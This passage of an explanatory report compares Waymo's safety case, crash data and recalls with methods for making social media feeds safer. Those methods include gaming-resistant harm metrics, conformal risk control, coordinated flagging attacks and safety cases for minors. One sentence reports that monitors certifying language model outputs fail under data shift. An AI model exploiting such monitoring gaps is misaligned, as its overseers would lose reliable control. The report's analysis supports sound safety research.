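| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where it drives most. It also assumes that police records miss 32 per cent of human injury crashes. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be 74 per cent. The result for serious crashes is less precise because it comes from only about three crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

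The law requires Waymo to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Waymo publishes the ID numbers of the crash reports it used in its safety analysis, so other researchers can repeat it. No platform offers comparable data on people its feed may have harmed.

The comparison has limits. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways. The figures also can't show how much of the improvement comes from Waymo's safety case, because there is no similar fleet without one.

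### Failures that the crash rate missed

In August 2025, Waymo released software that used a new method to predict what other vehicles would do. This method interacted with an existing rule against blocking buses, so the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way. Those cars drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains that the rule had not caused this behaviour before. STPA is designed to find this kind of unsafe combination.

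Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and every car had a fix by 17 November. A week later, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask about 19 incidents that Austin's school district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district wanted Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

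Waymo's fix for freeway construction zones also proved inadequate. The timeline combines NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with two press reports, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars pass closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix |
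| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco, and Waymo restricts freeway driving the next day |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software |
| 25 June | Freeway service begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |
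| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

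On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent remedy at the end of the month. The other concerns police directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision that occurred after something briefly blocked a car's view of an officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

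The closed-lane incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they did not affect the injury rate. Like prevalence, that rate is an average, so it can look excellent while a specific danger persists. Several cars can also make the same mistake on the same day because they run the same software. Outsiders can't tell whether the June update made the incidents rarer because they don't know how many freeway miles the cars drove before and after it.

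Waymo's monitoring found the problem, and the company stopped the service in May without waiting for an injury. But it then judged the cars ready to return, and the incidents resumed. A regulator that could act on a hazard before it caused harm provided a second check.

Waymo can also restrict the conditions in which its cars drive when it lacks a fix. For example, according to NHTSA, by 20 April 2026 Waymo had placed tighter weather limits on all the cars affected by a problem with flooded roads while it worked on a permanent remedy.

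### How feeds compare

| | Waymo | Large feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Defined loss | Collisions and injuries, by severity | Broad legal categories, such as harm to minors |
| Operating limits | Approved cities, roads, weather and mileage | Some rules by age or topic, but few published limits on what one person sees over time |
| Benchmark | Human drivers on similar streets | None agreed, and results vary with the baseline |
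| Evidence before release | Simulations, track tests and road tests | Offline replay and A/B tests, often with engagement as a target |
| Who approves release | A Safety Board | Seldom public; Facebook's managers weighed a safety fix against engagement |
| Monitoring | Staff who watch for new hazards and can suspend the service | Prevalence estimates, complaints and sometimes long-term control groups |
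| Incident reporting | Crash reports that the law requires and researchers can use | Yearly risk reports and removal totals, with no comparable record of harm to individuals |
| Outside review | A voluntary audit of procedures; regulators that can restrict driving or require a recall | Compulsory yearly audits in the EU; regulators that can demand data and impose fines |

Feeds do better in two respects. The EU requires audits of very large platforms and publication of the results, whereas Waymo's audit was voluntary and the company announced the outcome itself. Platforms can also randomly assign millions of users to different feeds. Waymo can't randomly replace human drivers with its own cars on the same journeys, so it has to adjust its benchmark.

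### Four conditions for control

*Engineering a Safer Recommender System* (Liu and Dean, 2022) uses control engineering to explain why a feed is harder to make safe than a car. Liu and Dean write that controlling any process requires a goal that includes safety limits, actions that affect the process, a model that predicts those effects, and observations of the result. The first three columns of the table below summarise their comparison, and the last adds what a platform could still do.

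| Condition | Car | Feed | What a platform could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach the destination without a collision | Get clicks without making the user more depressed | Set a limit on repeated exposure |
| Action | Steering and braking, with known effects | Choosing posts, while much else affects the user | Test the effect of each change on random groups |
| Model | Physics and driving data | Predicts clicks better than moods | Study users' moods over months, with their consent |
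| Observation | Sensors that engineers can choose | Clicks and viewing time | Ask users how they are |

Some of these gaps are inherent in the subject. A psychology student and a teenager in crisis might watch the same 40 videos about despair, and the platform's records would look identical. Questionnaires help only a little in identifying which individuals are at risk. Suppose 2 per cent of teenage users are seriously depressed, and a questionnaire detects 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. It would flag 114 out of 1,000 teenagers, of whom only 16 would be seriously depressed.

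A platform could still use the same questionnaire to find out whether a new ranking makes teenagers worse off on average. If the ranking raised the true rate of depression from 2 to 3 per cent, the share of teenagers flagged would rise from 11.4 to 12.1 per cent. A platform would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase with about 33,000 completed questionnaires from each group. Facebook or TikTok could collect that many, so the inability to tell a user's state of mind from clicks does not fully explain why platforms measure so little of this harm.

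Companies and lawmakers could choose to close the gaps that have nothing to do with psychology. A platform doesn't need a theory of depression to publish its safety limits, keep a record of serious incidents, or let someone outside the product team block a launch.

Liu and Dean attribute Facebook's 2018 failure to the model condition, because the company did not anticipate that rewarding long comments would increase hostility. Their explanation is convincing for the launch, but it does not account for managers' later reluctance to extend a fix that might reduce interaction. By then the goal was at fault, because it included no firm limit on hostility.

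### Is social media a product like any other?

The Scientific American opinion article *We Need Product Safety Regulations for Social Media* argues that platforms should meet safety standards, as carmakers and drug companies do. Cars and medicines were also dangerous when they first went on sale, and regulators learned how to make them safer through research and lawsuits. If a feed recommends harmful posts faster than moderators can remove them, the article treats this as unsafe design, not just bad moderation. It admits that nobody yet knows exactly what the standards should be, and calls for a law to give researchers the data they need to develop them.

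Howell (2026), in *Regulating Social Media Safety*, considers the comparison misleading. A small part that comes off a toy endangers any young child who swallows it, but a video about food may be harmless to most people and dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. The platform may be unable to tell who is at risk. Howell argues that the user and the platform produce the harm together, so they should share responsibility.

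Her argument is strongest against automatic liability. If a platform had to pay whenever a food video harmed someone, it might hide recipes from everybody. But variation between people does not rule out safety methods. Medicines also affect people differently, and regulators respond with trials, warnings for vulnerable groups and continued monitoring. Crashes, too, often depend on what someone else does, which is why Waymo tests its cars against other drivers' mistakes.

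A platform also learns more about a user over time. It may not know that the first video about sadness will hurt a teenager, but it knows when such videos have filled most of her feed for two weeks. It could be required to look for such patterns and test safeguards against them without being held responsible for every unhappy user. Even then, it would be able to show much less than Waymo can, because reduced exposure is much easier to demonstrate than reduced harm.

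### Who decides which speech is unsafe?

Rules for feeds can be misused for political ends, a risk that rules for cars mostly avoid. A limit on "hostile" posts could help a government hide criticism, or let a company favour the politicians it likes while calling this a safety measure. The Scientific American article acknowledges that some repressive governments already abuse orders to remove content.

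Regulators can limit design features such as autoplay and endless feeds without judging what anyone says, but many of the hazards in earlier sections depend on content. Even a limit on repetition requires someone to decide which videos share a topic, and a rule against too many videos about death could hide reports from a war.

Mistakes can also affect one group more than another. Suppose a classifier for hostile posts wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless posts by a government's supporters and 6 per cent of those by its opponents. If each side writes 10,000 harmless posts, the supporters lose reach on 200 and the opponents on 600, even though the rule mentions neither side. The classifier's overall error rate on these posts, 4 per cent, would not show the difference.

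A platform could test for this by having people with different political views review a random sample of the posts it limited. It could also publish the limit and let authors appeal. These steps would make abuse easier to detect, but they wouldn't settle who should set the limit. Leaving the decision to platforms doesn't avoid the problem, since their ranking systems already decide how many people see lawful posts.

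## Two proposals for formal guarantees on feeds

Waymo sets its safety targets before it evaluates a release. A platform could similarly choose a numerical limit for a feed and then prove mathematically that the feed stays within it. Researchers have proposed two ways to get such a proof. One makes a published safety metric harder for the platform to manipulate, and the other tunes a filter so that users reject no more than a chosen share of recommendations.

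### How a platform can game a safety metric

Suppose a regulator tells a video platform to keep the average harm score of the videos it recommends to minors at or below 0.20. A classifier gives each video a score from 0 to 1, and the metric is

metric = Σ (share of recommendations × harm score)

The platform could comply by recommending fewer harmful videos. But it could also keep recommending them with a different thumbnail or caption that the classifier scores lower, as Burnat and Davidson (2026) point out in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*. Tests with HateCheck have already shown how easily a change of wording can cause a classifier to make mistakes.

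This can happen without anyone at the platform intending it. If engineers test many thumbnails and keep those that raise viewing time without raising the metric, they will tend to pick versions that the classifier misses. Burnat and Davidson model this problem mathematically but do not document a platform where it has happened.

The solution starts with semantic classes, which are groups of versions that mean the same thing and are equally harmful. One example groups "I hate women" with "I absolutely loathe women" and two similar sentences. To form the classes, the auditor publishes rules on which changes count as mere presentation, what must stay the same (such as the group under attack), and how confident reviewers must be that two versions match. Software then links the matching pairs and puts all linked versions in one class. Long chains are risky because each link may look correct while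 the versions at the two ends differ in meaning.

Every version in a class then gets the highest score in that class. Burnat and Davidson call this the semantic envelope. The table shows the harmful classes in their main example.

| Harmful class | Score of original | Score of altered version | Score of both after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

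Swapping versions no longer changes the metric. The repaired metric also limits how much harmful content the feed can contain:

harmful share of recommendations ≤ repaired metric / coverage

Coverage is the lowest repaired score of any harmful class, here 0.85. Each harmful recommendation therefore adds at least 0.85 to the sum before averaging. If the average is 0.20, at most 0.20 / 0.85 = 0.235, or 23.5 per cent, of recommendations can be harmful. Without the repair, a harmful recommendation might add only 0.10. The limit would then be 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.0, or 200 per cent, which is uninformative because the share of harmful recommendations can never exceed 100 per cent.

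Burnat and Davidson also calculated how much harmful content a platform would show if it maximised engagement within the limit of 0.20. It could fill the entire feed with harmful content under the original metric, but the harmful share would be 7.4 per cent under the repaired one. Giving each version its class's average score would also stop the swapping, but the harmful share would be 14.6 per cent.

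In 500 randomly generated examples, the harmful share averaged 100 per cent under the original metric and 11.6 per cent under the repaired one. The platform's engagement measure fell from 0.887 to 0.684, so a real platform would have a strong reason to resist the repair. For all these tests, the researchers invented the scores and engagement values, and made the altered versions slightly more engaging than the originals.

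### What the bound assumes

The proof holds whatever mix of content the platform chooses, but only under several assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| All versions in a class are equally harmful, and the auditor has labeled the class correctly | The platform can concentrate on the mislabeled versions |
| The classifier gives at least one version of every harmful class a high score | If the best score in one class is 0.05, the ceiling is 4.0 and says nothing |
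| The platform uses only the kinds of change that the rules cover | A new kind of edit can escape the repair |
| The platform cannot influence the rules or corrupt the classifier | It can lobby for rules that suit it or lower the scores directly |
| The auditor knows the true mix of recommendations | A sample may understate exposure |

The auditor can allow for labeling errors by adding a margin to the ceiling. With coverage of 0.90 and a margin of 0.18, the ceiling rises from 0.222 to 0.402. The margin has to cover the worst version in a class because, even with an average error rate of 1 per cent, the platform may be able to show everyone the one version in a hundred that the auditor got wrong.

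Stricter rules for matching versions reduce such errors but can weaken the bound. In a smaller example, a stricter rule split one harmful class in two, which left the low-scoring version in a class by itself, and coverage fell from 0.85 to 0.10.

The ceiling may also be too high to be useful. The least suspicious harmless item in the main example scores 0.05, so even a completely harmless feed would have a ceiling of 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9 per cent. Platforms that publish prevalence figures put them far below 1 per cent. An auditor could avoid this by rounding scores above 0.5 up to 1 and the rest down to 0. In the example, the ceiling would then equal the true harmful share, but in practice a false alarm about one version would count against its whole class.

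### Limiting unwanted recommendations

In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) use a statistical method called conformal risk control to limit the share of unwanted videos. They count a video as unwanted if the user flags it, for instance with a "Not Interested" button.

The data came from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. About 29 per cent of the sampled users flagged at least one video in a month, and more than 95 per cent of these users flagged fewer than one in a hundred of the videos they saw. People watched flagged and unflagged videos for similar lengths of time, so a system that maximises viewing time would not avoid unwanted videos.

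The method needs a model that predicts how likely a user is to flag a video. The platform sets aside records that it did not use to train the model, called the calibration set. It tries different filter thresholds on these records and measures what share of the remaining recommendations users had flagged. It then picks the least strict threshold that satisfies

n / (n + 1) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of calibration users, R is the average share of unwanted videos in their filtered feeds, and α is the target. The next table uses invented figures for 999 users and a target of 2 per cent.

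| Minimum predicted chance that the user won't flag the video | Unwanted share, R | Left side of the formula | Meets target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.00% | 3.10% | No |
| 95% | 2.20% | 2.30% | No |
| 97% | 1.85% | 1.95% | Yes |
| 99% | 1.00% | 1.10% | Yes |

The platform would choose 97 per cent, because 99 per cent would remove more videos than necessary. The formula in effect adds an imaginary user whose whole feed is unwanted. This addition guarantees that the expected unwanted share for a new user is at most 2 per cent, if the new user is like a random draw from the same population as the calibration users. The guarantee holds even if the prediction model is inaccurate, but the filter then has to remove more videos.

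Removing videos can leave too few to fill the feed, so De Toni and colleagues replace them with videos that the user has already seen and did not flag. This works only if users do not flag these videos the second time, but they occasionally do. The feed missed its target when the team allowed any unflagged video as a replacement, but met it again when they allowed only videos that the user had watched for at least some time.

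The test used past data from 5,657 users, with four prediction models and lists of 20 videos. With one exception, the unwanted share fell by at least the intended amount. Recommendation quality also fell, more sharply when the filter removed videos without replacing them. To eliminate unwanted videos completely, the filter had to remove or replace the entire list.

Like prevalence, the guarantee covers only an average, so a target of 2 per cent would allow 20 users in 1,000 to receive nothing but unwanted videos. It also covers only what users flag, and a teenager absorbed in videos about self-harm may never flag one.

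### When users and videos change

The calibration is valid only while new users and videos resemble those used for calibration. Suppose adults flag 1 per cent of their filtered recommendations and teenagers flag 4 per cent. If a fifth of the calibration users are teenagers, the average is 1.6 per cent, within the 2 per cent target. If teenagers later make up half of all users, the average rises to 2.5 per cent, above the target, although no individual's tastes have changed.

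A platform that knows the new mix can give teenagers more weight when it calibrates the filter. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) allows for such corrections if the platform can quantify the change. Quantifying it is much harder when a new trend produces videos unlike any in the calibration set. Burnat and Davidson add that a platform could deliberately cause such a change by switching to different versions of harmful content after calibration.

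Frequent recalibration helps, but users can only flag videos that the feed shows them. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies a similar problem with language models. Standard methods missed their risk target in 14 of 16 tests in which the data changed after calibration. A monitor that also received feedback on withheld outputs met the target in all 16, partly by withholding any output it could not certify. The paper proves that if the data can change arbitrarily, a method that gets feedback only on released outputs cannot guarantee the target unless it releases nothing.

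If the same limit applies to feeds, a platform would have to judge some of the videos it filters out. It could have people or language models label a random sample, as Pinterest does with the content its users see. But those labels would show whether a video broke a policy or seemed harmful, not whether a particular user would have flagged it.

### When users manipulate the filter

A single threshold for everyone also lets a small group affect other people's feeds. In *With a Little Help From My Friends*, De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) simulated users who coordinate to flag videos they don't object to. Their flags raise the measured risk, so the platform makes the filter stricter for everyone.

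In the earlier example, if ten of the 1,000 users flagged everything, they would use up half of the 2 per cent allowance. The other users could then receive only about 1 per cent unwanted videos. The guarantee would still hold, but the filter would remove many videos that those other users wanted.

On the Kuaishou data, 1 per cent of users, acting together, reduced a standard measure of recommendation quality for everyone else by up to 20 per cent. Up to 80 per cent of recommendations were repeats. The most damaging attack required access to the system's private risk scores. When 0.2 per cent of users each flagged a tenth of their videos, quality fell by about 10 per cent if they knew those scores, but by only about 2 per cent if they chose videos with many likes. The attackers could not single out one category of video for suppression, because the filter responds to the number of flags,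 not their subject.

These attackers flagged too much, but fake accounts that never flag anything could have the opposite effect. If they made up a fifth of the calibration set, the average share of unwanted videos could be 2 per cent while real users received 2.5 per cent.

De Toni and colleagues propose giving each user a separate threshold, so that one user's flags don't affect another's filter. Under the strongest attack, this cut repeated videos by about 99 per cent while still meeting the risk target. It would also suit people with unusual sensitivities better than a shared threshold.

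The method needs enough data about each person. With a target of 2 per cent, the formula requires at least 49 calibration records, even from someone who has flagged nothing. The method also requires each person's reactions to stay much the same, which may not be true of a teenager entering a crisis. The results come from simulations on one platform's past data, so they don't show how real users would respond to such a filter.

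### Harm outside the feed

Both proposals measure what the feed recommends. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a recommender system that never shows harmful items but can still make people more likely to seek them elsewhere. The researchers were from Cornell University, Northeastern University and Meta.

In their model, a user either accepts a recommendation or looks for something independently, and may then find harmful material. The chance of a harmful choice is

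(1 − chance of accepting a recommendation) × share of independent choices that are harmful

If tastes never change, the second factor is fixed and the platform minimises harm by recommending whatever the user is most likely to accept, so adding a harm penalty to the system's objective makes no difference.

But the model also lets tastes move toward whatever the user chooses. Suppose a girl accepts 80 per cent of recommendations and a quarter of her independent choices are harmful. The chance of a harmful choice is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 per cent. The platform then recommends permitted videos about strict diets. She now accepts 85 per cent of recommendations, but 40 per cent of her independent choices are videos that promote eating disorders. The chance of a harmful choice rises to 0.15 × 0.40, or 6 per cent. She is worse off, even though her feed is more engaging and its prevalence of harmful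 videos is still zero.

Chee and colleagues tested the model with film ratings, counting a film as harmful if IMDb rated it "severe" for content such as violence or drug use. They compared a system that accounted for changing tastes with one that assumed fixed tastes. For action films, accounting for changing tastes reduced the chance of a harmful choice from 7.1 to 5.5 per cent and raised acceptance from 77.8 to 81.0 per cent. It also improved both measures in the other four genres.

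The films and ratings were real, but the team simulated people's choices and set how strongly each film would change their tastes. The study therefore shows that this kind of harm is possible, but doesn't measure how common it is. It also suggests that a platform could check whether a cleaner feed makes users safer by comparing what consenting users in two test groups search for elsewhere.

### A safety case for a feed shown to minors

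A mathematical bound could support one part of a safety case, which would also need evidence about how exposure affects people. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) provides a structure for such a case. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The structure connects claims about individual models to claims about the whole system, and covers trade-offs between safety and values such as privacy, fairness and personal autonomy.

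For a short-video feed, the top claim might be that the feed poses no unreasonable risk of serious harm to users aged 13 to 17. It would apply to named countries, languages and versions of the ranking. The table sketches five supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Best available evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minors rarely see banned videos, and none sees many | Prevalence from random samples, with a metric that resists swapping versions, and counts of heavily exposed users | Published results for minors, and labeling error rates for each language and version |
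| Permitted videos on one risky theme do not fill a minor's feed | Randomised tests of safeguards such as TikTok's dispersion models | Published results, and a limit based on evidence of harm |
| Safeguards keep working as users, videos and ranking change | Repeated calibration, long-term control groups and labels for a sample of filtered videos | A guarantee that survives new trends and deliberate manipulation |
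| Reducing exposure reduces harm, both on the platform and elsewhere | Long experiments that ask consenting teenagers about their mood and what they seek elsewhere | Good estimates of how much exposure harms whom |
| The benefits, remaining risks and restrictions are fair | Error rates for different groups, appeals, and advice from teenagers and parents | Agreement on which trade-offs are acceptable |

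Reviewers would also need reason to believe that the platform had looked for all the important hazards. The platform could provide an STPA, interviews with affected teenagers and a record of past incidents. None of these would prove its list of hazards was complete, but a reviewer could check whether the list missed any that other companies already knew about.

The fourth claim is the weakest, because a platform can show reduced exposure much more easily than reduced harm. Until it can show both, it can honestly make only a narrower top claim, that the feed keeps minors' exposure to specified material below a stated limit.

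Habli and colleagues also require an argument for what happens when a system leaves its intended conditions. A 14-year-old registered as an adult is outside those conditions, as is a user whose language the classifiers handle badly. The platform could apply the stricter feed whenever it was unsure of a user's age. In languages where it had not tested its classifiers, it could recommend only videos that people had reviewed. Some adults would then get a feed meant for teenagers, which the case would have to justify.

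The claim about fairness makes such downsides explicit. Suppose that, among 100,000 teenagers, a strict limit on videos about eating disorders prevents 150 dangerously concentrated feeds but hides recovery videos from 2,000 teenagers who want them. A looser limit prevents 120 such feeds and hides recovery videos from 300 who want them. The strict limit protects 30 more teenagers but hides videos that may help from 1,700 more.

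A platform can't use a formula to choose between these limits. Under the BIG argument, it would have to justify its choice in terms that the people affected could challenge. The argument also rules out arrangements in which one group bears the risks and gets none of the benefits. For example, if a classifier worked badly in Slovak, Slovak teenagers might see more harmful videos and also lose more harmless ones.

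Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer, and that safety cases can become a paper exercise. The review of the 2006 loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan highlighted this danger. A platform could reduce this risk by stating in advance which results would make it withdraw the top claim. For instance, if the share of teenagers with concentrated feeds exceeded the limit in any month, the platform would have to return to the previous ranking until it found the cause.
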